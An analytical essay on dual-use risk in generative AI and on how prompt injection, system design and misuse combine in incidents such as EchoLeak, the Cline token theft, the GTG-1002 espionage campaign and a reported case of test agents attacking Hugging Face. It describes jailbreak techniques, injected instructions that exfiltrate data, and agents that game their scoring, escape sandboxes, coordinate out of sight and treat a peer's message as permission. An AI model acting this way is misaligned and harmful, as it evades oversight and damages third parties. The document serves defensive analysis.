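A company buys an AI assistant because it can write whatever a user asks for. An employee with a grudge relies on the same ability when he asks it for a fake payment request in the finance director's style. His job may even entitle him to read the emails he wants the assistant to imitate.

### Two definitions

The European Union calls goods, software and technology dual-use if they have both civilian and military applications. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) argue that this definition fits only some language technology. They surveyed people in the field about their own draft definition, which covered any task that someone could intentionally use for a harmful purpose besides its main one. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 56% agreed with the draft, but most found it too vague. The final version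 defines dual use as the malicious reuse of code, data, models or other research products whose makers meant no harm.

This definition of dual use excludes unintended harm, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes. It also excludes tools whose main use is harmful. The example given is software that predicts which offenders will commit further crimes, though its makers would presumably dispute that its main use is harmful.

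*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* borrows Wikipedia's much wider definition of dual-use, which covers any technology that can serve more than one goal at a time. Read literally, this includes everyday objects such as tables. The monograph's examples are more helpful. Encryption protects stored data but also lets ransomware lock a victim's files, and anonymity tools protect attackers as well as ordinary users.

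The definitions also differ on whether dual-use is something people do with a tool, as Kaffee and colleagues define it, or a property the tool has before anyone misuses it, as the monograph defines it. A property is easier to compare with a vulnerability, which also exists before anyone exploits it, but the monograph's wide definition needs Kaffee and colleagues' reference to harm. Dual-use here therefore means the property of a capability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. WormGPT, a model trained specifically for malicious activities, falls outside Kaffee and colleagues' definition because its makers intended harm, but it relies on the same ability that models use to write honest business letters.

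### Harm without a failed safeguard

Much misuse doesn't involve a jailbreak, in which the user's wording keeps a model from refusing a request it should have refused. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email gets someone to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The model never receives the malicious document. To avoid writing phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write emails at all.

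They make a similar point about disinformation. Even a model that refused every request for a false statement could accurately summarise real news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

One way to tell a jailbreak from dual-use is to ask whether the provider, seeing only the text the model received, would have wanted the model to refuse. If so, and the user's wording got the model to answer anyway, the case is a jailbreak. If the provider would have been content with the answer, the harm comes from dual-use. In a third kind of case, the request is openly harmful and the model simply complies.

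### Better instruction-following and better scams

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, gave an early account of how models can be misused more widely as they get better at following instructions. Previous research on misuse had mostly examined models not trained to follow instructions, such as the original GPT-3. Kang and colleagues observed that the newer models could, like programs, store text under a name, join pieces of text together, carry out steps in order, and choose between steps depending on a condition.

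Attackers can build an unwanted program out of harmless code fragments already in a computer's memory. Kang and colleagues treated a language model's abilities as similar fragments and adapted three techniques from software attacks: disguising terms that a filter looks for, dividing a request so that the model reassembles it, and placing the request in a fictional scenario. The comparison also suggests a limit on prompt filters. Nobody can reliably predict what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it, so a filter may be unable to tell what a complicated prompt will produce until the model has answered it.

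OpenAI's models were tested on 25 scenarios, five for each of five malicious uses. A request counted as successful if it passed both the input and output filters and the model gave a usable answer. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Request | Hate speech | Conspiracy theories | Phishing | Scams | Fake product enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
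| Disguised terms | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Divided request | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Invented situation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first row matters more for dual-use than the attacks the paper emphasises, because a plain request was enough in 13 of the 25 scenarios. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered scams and fake product enthusiasm malicious. If so, a fraudster could use the model even though its filters worked as intended.

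Human raters then judged scam emails from several models on a five-point scale. The original GPT-3 scored 1.66 for how convincing its first emails were. A version with further training, text-davinci-003, scored 4.31, and ChatGPT scored 4.42. In a separate test, the emails were tailored to a person's circumstances, such as sudden medical debt. The original GPT-3 scored 2.04 for personalisation, and ChatGPT scored 4.26. The training that made these models better assistants seems to have also made them better at writing scam emails. However, the raters knew they were taking part in a study, so their scores don't show how many people would have sent money.

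The cost estimate compares a model with a very poorly paid human. Kang and colleagues started from the lowest call-centre wage in a 2007 report, adjusted it to about $1.80 an hour, and assumed that writing an email takes as long as a median call, or 200 seconds:

$1.80 × 200 / 3,600 = $0.10

The estimated cost of a model-generated email is between $0.0064 and $0.016. The lower figure uses the price of text-davinci-003, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, and implies an email of about 320 tokens. The higher figure is harder to reproduce because it supposedly uses a price of $0.0003 per token, and 320 tokens at that rate would cost almost $0.10, about as much as a human-written email. The conclusion that models were cheaper therefore depended mostly on the lower estimate. Neither figure includes the cost of getting past filters, finding victims or collecting their money.

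OpenAI blocked many of the specific prompts after the researchers reported them in January 2023, but modified versions still worked. Criminals also acquired their own models. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* describes the interfaces of WormGPT and FraudGPT as about as easy to use as ChatGPT's.

Three years after Kang and colleagues' paper, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* reported on workshops with 43 experts in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Experts in all five fields said generative AI helps attackers produce more material faster and with less skill, while defenders hope to use it for detection, investigations and victim support. They expected attackers to get ahead at first, with defenders catching up later. These predictions are informed opinion rather than measurement,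 and the paper also cites analyses that found the harm to elections subtler than people had feared.

### The same question from a defender and an attacker

Suppose a software maker announces a flaw in a widely used mail server and releases an update that fixes it. Two people then send a model identical requests for a script that tests whether someone could break into a given server through the flaw. The same script would help a company's security engineer find which of its servers still need the update and help an attacker find companies that haven't installed it.

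A filter that sees only this text must treat them alike. If it refuses a share q of such requests, it turns away a share q of the defenders and lets through a share 1 − q of the attackers. The two error rates always add up to 100%:

q + (1 − q) = 1

A more intelligent filter can't improve on this, because the text doesn't show the user's purpose. Asking users to state it doesn't help much either, since an attacker can claim to be testing his own system.

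*Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policies by the security company Irregular, suggests considering how advanced the technique is, the user's history and the timing, as well as the likely use of a request. Basic techniques matter less because people can easily find them elsewhere. Expert techniques are harder to find, and the relatively few people who need them mostly work for organisations that a provider can check. A user who has done defensive research for a year is less risky to help than a new user who immediately asks for advanced attack methods. A script for a newly announced flaw is dangerous while many servers lack the update and much less so once most have it.

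Irregular also lists five possible responses, of which a provider might use several here.

| Response | When it might suit this request |
|---|---|
| Allow | The flaw is old and nearly everyone has installed the update |
| Allow and monitor | Anna has a long record of similar work on her own company's servers |
| Allow after verification | Anna is new to the service but can prove where she works |
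| Refuse and monitor | The user is unknown, and the flaw became public yesterday |
| Refuse | The user asks for a tool to break into many companies at once |

Irregular says a reasonable policy might refuse scripts for flaws that have only just become public. But that is when Anna most needs to know which servers to update first, and an attacker with other tools won't wait. This policy makes sense only if she can quickly prove who she is.

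### Why judging text by its meaning has limits

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can be guaranteed to recognise all harmful text, and offer two results from theoretical computer science.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, if some programs behave that way and others don't. Behaving like malware is one example, so no filter can be right about all the code a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also concerns every possible program, and a filter could be wrong about some very strange ones while handling nearly all the code that people actually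 request.

Their own result applies to outputs of limited length. It makes two assumptions:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user specifies, such as a cipher.
2. If a text is forbidden, a transformed version is also forbidden for anyone who can reverse the transformation.

Suppose the provider permits some texts and forbids others. Take a forbidden text y and a permitted text z. There is a reversible transformation that turns y into z, and the user may know how to undo it. The filter can't distinguish an ordinary z from a disguised y, so by the second assumption it would have to forbid z, which contradicts the premise that z is permitted. The provider can avoid this contradiction only by permitting everything or forbidding everything.

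The proof is valid, but the attack it describes is hard to carry out. A transformation that turns instructions for tax fraud into a note about the weather would, in general, have to contain the instructions, and someone who already has them doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real attackers would need a transformation they can choose without knowing the answer, such as ordinary encryption. Its output usually looks like nonsense, so a filter could block it, but that would also block some legitimate uses of encoded text. The proof also applies only to filters that check the output alone. A filter that checks the question and the answer together, like Anthropic's later classifiers, has more information to use.

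The results rule out a perfect filter, but they give no reason to think that a good one must fail often. Glukhov and colleagues conclude from them that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring as well as classification.

### Harmful results from harmless parts

They also describe an attack that doesn't depend on disguise, which they call a mosaic prompt. A user asks for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and assembles them outside the model. The individual functions in a piece of ransomware can be benign, so a filter that judged each one correctly would permit them all. The user needs to know how the parts fit together, which limits who can do this, although Glukhov and colleagues think the model might supply that knowledge too.

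*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests misuse that involves more than one model. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but harmful one. A strong model will do the first, and a weak model with little safety training will do the second. Formally, the attacker has a set of models and a test r(o) that equals 1 if an output o is what they want. In each round they choose a model and a prompt based on all previous outputs, and they succeed if they get an output with r(o) = 1 within N rounds. Ordinary misuse is the case where the set contains only one model.

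In one experiment, the goal was to produce useful code with a deliberate security flaw, of the kind an attacker might slip into a public software project. The experiment used 100 programming questions, each with three possible flaws. The strong model wrote a secure solution from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model then altered the solution to add the flaw. The table shows some of the success rates, in per cent.

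| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, task split into steps | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

On its own, Claude 3 Opus scored zero because it nearly always refused. The middle column is an important control because it shows that splitting the task helped only when a stronger model did the hard part. The jump from about 3% to 43% is the largest in the study, and Mistral 7B completed nearly a quarter of the tasks without help. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, and a model wrote the questions, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The attack didn't bypass any safeguard in the strong model, which wrote secure code, as its provider would want.

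Jones and colleagues conclude that developers can't establish whether a model is safe to release by testing it in isolation, and that they need to keep testing after release, because someone else's new model may change what an attacker can do with theirs. The strong model supplied only ordinary code, which an attacker could also have copied from a textbook or hired a programmer to write, so its help may have mattered little. Such help matters more as models begin to do work that few people could do for themselves.

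### Whether dual-use is a vulnerability at all

If a system can help with harm while all its parts work properly, it isn't obvious that it has a vulnerability. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* lists phishing and automated malware as attacks that the technology enables, and puts "GenAI vulnerabilities", such as invented facts and unpredictability, in a separate list. Narayanan and Kapoor provide most of the argument for keeping them apart:

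1. Whether a text does harm depends on who uses it and how.
2. The model lacks this information, because a malicious user can withhold it.
3. So no change to the model can prevent misuse without also preventing legitimate use.
4. If no change to a thing could remove a problem, the problem isn't a vulnerability of that thing.

The last premise is added here because the conclusion needs something like it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss where safety comes from and don't argue about the word "vulnerability".

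They allow a few exceptions to the first premise, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They originally also listed intimate images made without a person's consent, but withdrew that example because a model can't know whether the person consented. Their correction weakens the third premise a little. They accept that refusing all nude images is a worthwhile trade-off that many developers make, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. So preventing misuse inside the model also blocks legitimate uses, and for some capabilities that loss is acceptable.

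The second premise applies better to a chatbot than to an agent. A model that writes one email doesn't receive the malicious attachment, but an agent that researches the target, writes the email, takes over the account and copies out the data receives most of the context. Its user would struggle to hide the purpose. They could split the job among separate sessions or models, as Jones and colleagues did, but that takes extra work and some skill.

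The fourth premise seems wrong. Security engineers call prompt injection a vulnerability even though nobody knows how to change a model so that it never follows an injected instruction. Even if the premise held for models, a system can have information that the model lacks, such as the user's identity and earlier requests.

The argument on the other side starts from the provider's own rules:

1. The provider's policy permits some uses and forbids others.
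2. The system carries out forbidden requests when they look like permitted ones.
3. A system that does what its policy forbids has a weakness in its design or operation.
4. People can exploit this weakness to do harm, which makes it a vulnerability.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. If a knife maker prints "not for use as a weapon" on the box, a stabbing doesn't reveal a weakness in the knife, because the maker has only expressed a wish. The premise also makes vulnerabilities depend on what providers write down. If OpenAI didn't forbid scams in 2023, Kang and colleagues' plain requests exposed no vulnerability, but adding a ban on scams to the terms of service would have created one.

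Ordinary security also depends on policy, which weakens the second objection. If Maria opens a contract, it is a breach only if the company doesn't allow her to. The knife is a better objection, but it only fits some models. A knife maker has no part in what happens after the sale, whereas a provider that runs a model on its own computers processes every request and can close accounts. If the provider could distinguish many forbidden uses from permitted ones by keeping records or checking identities, but doesn't, its system has a weakness that it could reduce. The comparison is much closer for a model that anyone can download and run privately.

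The absence of workable checks on who uses the capability can therefore be a vulnerability, but the capability itself is not. This still leaves room for safeguards in the model. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of the criticisms of model-level control compelling, though it aims to structure the debate rather than settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves object to treating refusal training as the main defence, but they say it isn't useless.

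### How much models help people who lack skills

The risk also depends on how much a model adds to what people could do without it, which researchers call uplift. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to assess this marginal risk for each kind of misuse. Citing earlier joint work, they report that openly available models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantially to the risk of people making intimate images without consent. That assessment dates from early 2024, and its finding about software flaws may well not hold for models released since.

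Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on uplift in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The others could use the internet but no language models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with safety training but no instructions on how to do the work.

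On the main measure, completion of the three core tasks, 4 of 77 people in the group with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that models are useless to novices, since the 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference was just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

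Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but the data most likely reflect a modest benefit.

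*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people do at a computer. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of the models. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information with possible harmful uses. The providers were probably willing to release some of that information, in which case the figure illustrates dual-use more than weak safeguards.

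The gap may reflect both the manual skill that laboratory work requires, which a chatbot can't teach, and wrong advice from the models. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the first explanation. In support of the second, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to use and how to assemble them. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this in one of the tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

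The trial's result may hold for some years if manual skill was the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle was wrong advice, the result describes the models of mid-2025 and is already out of date. The analysis of the conversations makes wrong advice a more plausible explanation. However, better advice doesn't prove that more people would succeed in the lab, and testing that would require repeating the trial with current models.

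### Classifiers, monitoring and verified access

Classifiers can block a subject like chemical weapons almost entirely, but they have much less information to act on when someone requests an email or the script that Anna wants.

Monitoring adds the information that a single request lacks. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask Anna's question is an attacker, so the odds are 1 to 999. The question alone can't change those odds, since defenders and attackers ask it in the same words. But suppose attackers are three times as likely as defenders to make certain kinds of follow-up request, such as asking about servers that belong to many unrelated companies. If each follow-up is independent evidence, the odds after k of them are

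3ᵏ × 1/999

After five requests, the probability that the user is an attacker is about 20%, and after ten it is about 98%. An operator would need more requests in practice because real ones aren't independent, but the calculation shows why Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to review an account after the fact than to judge one query. They add that analysts can also use a completed attack as evidence of the user's intent. By then some harm may have happened, although the prospect of losing an account or facing prosecution may deter others.

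An attacker can defeat this by spreading requests over several accounts. Identity checks make that harder because they tie the requests to one person or organisation. Irregular describes levels of verification that range from a phone number to the full checks banks carry out on their customers, with more advanced capabilities available at the higher levels. Under such a scheme, Anna could get her script within minutes of the announcement, but an independent researcher or someone at a small firm unknown to the provider might wait much longer.

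Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab late in 2026, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its leading Gemini models and its specialised science models. The article also reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends combining restricted access with screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

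Even good monitoring and verification can miss an attacker who combines models. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the strong model's provider would have seen only requests for secure code, and the attacker could have run the weak model privately, with nobody monitoring it. The remaining defense is to stop the harm where it would occur. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for instance, work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

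But generative AI can also weaken such defences. Platforms find known images of child abuse by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of earlier images. This works because a fairly limited number of images has historically circulated repeatedly. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* cites concern that a flood of unique images could overwhelm the organisations that handle reports.

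The employee with a grudge would pass an identity check, because he has a company login and his job involves writing letters. A single request for a letter in the director's style gives a monitoring system almost nothing to detect. The company's best protection is probably a rule that someone phones the director before paying, which would also catch a forgery the employee wrote without AI.

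## How the three classes combine in real incidents

The employee with a grudge needs only the assistant's ordinary abilities, but the supplier's hidden line works only if the model follows it and the assistant can send the contract out. Most well-documented incidents look more like the supplier's attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive categories because so many real attacks combine several techniques.

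Laboratory studies are a limited guide to how the three classes combine in real incidents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* scored the 85 papers it reviewed on four aspects of quality, and real-world applicability received the lowest score, 2.9 out of 5.

### The removal test

A class of vulnerability was necessary to an incident if the incident would not have happened without it. The result of this test depends on what the system is assumed to be like without the vulnerability, so each class needs a fixed alternative for comparison.

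| Class | What the test supposes instead |
|---|---|
| Prompt-sensitivity | The model responds only to what a request means and to who is entitled to make it |
| Architectural complexity | A component that goes wrong can't affect anything outside its own task |
| Dual-use | Everyone who can give the system instructions has a legitimate purpose |

The dual-use row changes the users but not the capability. An assistant that couldn't read or write would never do any harm, so removing the capability would make dual-use appear necessary in every incident.

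A class of vulnerability can be necessary to an incident without being the best one to fix. Suppose only the assistant's service account can open a certain contract. The supplier can get the contract with a hidden instruction, which depends on prompt-sensitivity and architectural complexity. The employee with a grudge can ask the assistant for it, which depends on dual-use and architectural complexity. Fixing prompt-sensitivity would stop the supplier but not the employee, while replacing the service account would stop both.

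Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looks for cut sets, the smallest combinations of controls that block every route to a given harm. In his scenario, a widely used add-on or shared memory carries a dormant rule, a later email activates it, and agents with enough authority delete files and backups. Deleting the email does not remove the rule from the agents' memory, and replacing the model does not remove the add-on. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that completed the whole scenario. He warns that demonstrations of the individual steps are not evidence that anyone has combined them.

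### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant much like Maria's, with access to its user's mail and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw, officially identified as CVE-2025-32711.

The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The email sat in the mailbox until the recipient asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it along with other material. The instruction in the email led Copilot to add an image to its answer, with sensitive details from the recipient's files in the image's web address. The recipient's program then loaded the image automatically, which sent those details to the attacker. The attack had to get past several safeguards.

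| Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the attack |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request to its recipient |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It missed one way of writing them |
| A list of sites from which images may load | A Microsoft service on the list could fetch pages from elsewhere |

The attack depended on both prompt-sensitivity and architectural complexity. If Copilot had treated the email only as text to read, and not as instructions, it would not have put the image in its answer. Without a route to an outside server, the details would have stayed on the user's screen even if Copilot had followed the email's instructions. The attack did not depend on dual-use. The attacker had no access to Copilot, and the employee who asked the question was entitled to ask it, so a check on the users would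 not have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral believe that strictly separating outside text from trusted text could have blocked the attack, and they suggest tagging outside text as having no authority. Tags would probably have made the attack harder, but attackers have beaten similar defences by adapting to them. Tightly controlling outgoing requests would have worked even if the tags had failed.

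They also call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone turned prompt injection into concrete data theft from a production system, a claim that needs qualifying. Aim Labs built a working demonstration and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher reported in February 2024. It too began with an email containing an injected instruction. Copilot searched the user's inbox and hid what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Labs had found the same combination of injected instructions and access to user data, with a different way of sending the data out that didn't require a click.

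### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an automated job that used Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues, which are public bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can open. The job put each issue's title into Claude's prompt and allowed Claude to run commands.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account of what followed. The sorting job looked fairly safe because it could read the project's code and write to issues but could not change the code. However, it shared a store of reusable files with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing software under Cline's name. An instruction in an issue title could therefore make Claude run code that tampered with the shared files, which could then expose the credentials.

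The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), he tried several times to reach the company but got no useful reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an unknown party used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

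The token was very likely stolen through a planted issue. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the shared files around the end of January, and he called the sorting job the most obvious way in, but said this was unconfirmed. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. The issue was opened on 28 January and contained a planted instruction that closely resembled Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible. Bargury couldn't recover the code that the instruction pointed to, so the evidence is incomplete.

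If that reconstruction is right, the removal test gives the same result as for EchoLeak. Claude would not have run the attacker's code if it had treated the title as data. If the sorting job had been unable to run commands, or had not shared files with the publishing job, a planted title could at worst have produced a bad comment. Dual-use wasn't necessary, because the people entitled to instruct Claude were Cline's maintainers, whose purposes were legitimate.

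But by this test, a cause outside the three classes was also necessary. If Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February, the thief could not have published eight days later. An earlier reply to Khan's report might have prevented the theft. Both are organisational failures that could have happened at a company that had never used AI.

The sorting job used Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted attacks better than any other model in the public prompt-injection competition. In a copy of Cline's project, it followed Khan's planted text in every test. Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran, but the contrast with the competition result is large enough to matter. A model's average resistance across many scenarios and attackers is weak evidence of its resistance in one set-up that an attacker can study in advance.

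Cline and Bargury disagree about how serious this was. Rizwan rates the actual effect on users as low, since the added program was harmless and nobody accessed user data. Bargury thinks the severity could hardly be higher, because the token let its holder send any code to everyone who installed the program. Rizwan is right about the harm done, and Bargury about the harm that was possible. Rizwan himself writes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine.

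### A chain of probabilities

An attack that depends on several steps succeeds only if all of them do. With invented numbers for the supplier's attack, suppose the assistant follows an injected instruction 5% of the time, a permission check lets every resulting action through, and the assistant completes the task 80% of the time:

0.05 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.04

So 4% of attempts succeed. Now the company installs a check that stops nine actions in ten:

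0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.004

The success rate falls to 0.4%, which looks like a good result. But by the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Without the check, about 100 emails would give the same chance, so the check makes the attacker send ten times as many. A program can easily write the extra emails, although 1,000 strange emails are easier to notice than 100.

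By contrast, a rule that removes the action altogether sets the middle factor to zero. If the assistant has no way to send a file outside the company, the product stays zero however many attempts are made. The rule must cover every route, though. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, so EchoLeak used an image to get data out.

The 98% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the check always blocks the same 90% of texts and always passes the other 10%, a supplier who sends one text 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because the check will probably block that text every time. He does much better if he varies the text and learns which versions pass, because each attempt with a passing version again has a 4% chance of success.

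The same problem affects many companies at once. Matsuoka lists correlated exposure as one reason his scenario could be so damaging, since agents that share a model or an add-on tend to fail together. If the supplier sends a single text to 1,000 companies that all use this check, there is a 90% chance that nobody loses anything and a 10% chance that about 40 companies do. The average is four losses, the same as with independent attempts, but when losses do occur, there are about ten times as many as the average.

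The steps within a single attempt can also depend on each other. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each one is the probability that the step succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded. A check that is itself a language model may fail on the same text as the assistant, for the same reasons. If it passes half of the actions that the text has led the assistant to attempt, the success rate is 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 2%, five times the company's figure.

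### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which the users themselves were the attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

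Claude's training should have made it refuse such work, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. They also built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. The framework used MCP to connect the agents to mostly standard, freely available security tools. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work.

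Dual-use was clearly necessary for this incident, because the group could not have used Claude in its campaign if only people with legitimate purposes had access to it. The group's requests also raise the same difficulty as Anna's.

The false claim to be testing defences is harder to classify. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so ignoring the claim would probably have delayed the campaign. But a model that gave such claims no weight would turn away honest testers, so responding to one isn't clearly prompt-sensitivity. Claude had no way to check whether the claim was true, which points more to missing user verification, a dual-use problem, than to a weakness in how the model handles wording. Someone who counts every successful deception of a model as a jailbreak would disagree, and the published account doesn't include the conversations that could settle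 the question.

The campaign could not have reached its scale without the connected tools. Claude could still have given advice, but the group's own staff would have had to carry it out at some 30 organisations. A state-sponsored group could probably have managed some of the break-ins anyway, since the tools were in common use. Unlike in EchoLeak and Cline, where the weak connections were inside the victims' systems, the attackers built these connections themselves, so no administrator at Anthropic could have tightened their permissions. The company could only change how its model behaved and close accounts.

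Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this. CyberScoop quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. He also said that existing products already detect the techniques. Anthropic replied that it had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concern about transparency. Beaumont's point about detection does little to weaken Anthropic's account, because Anthropic also says that the tools were ordinary and that what was new was how little people had to do. The lack of public evidence is more serious, because outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate.

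### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Many of the agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had attacked the agents, and nobody had asked them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

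OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

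Many of these agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat. Most already had the answer the test required, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. But OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

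Architectural complexity was necessary for this incident to happen. Weaknesses in shared infrastructure let agents communicate and reach the internet, which should both have been blocked. Stricter isolation would have kept their cheating inside the test.

Because the agents could communicate, their attempts were also no longer independent. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they were isolated, about one agent would escape on average. If they shared what they found, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed and tell all the others.

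Prompt-sensitivity played a part, although nobody planted an instruction. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the action it was considering was unauthorised. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated the message as permission. The other agent had no authority to give permission, so this is the same failure as obeying the supplier's email. This failure probably helped the attack grow, but it doesn't explain how the trouble started, because agents had begun trying to cheat before they found the board.

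OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This isn't prompt-sensitivity as defined here, because a system prompt is supposed to change what a model does.

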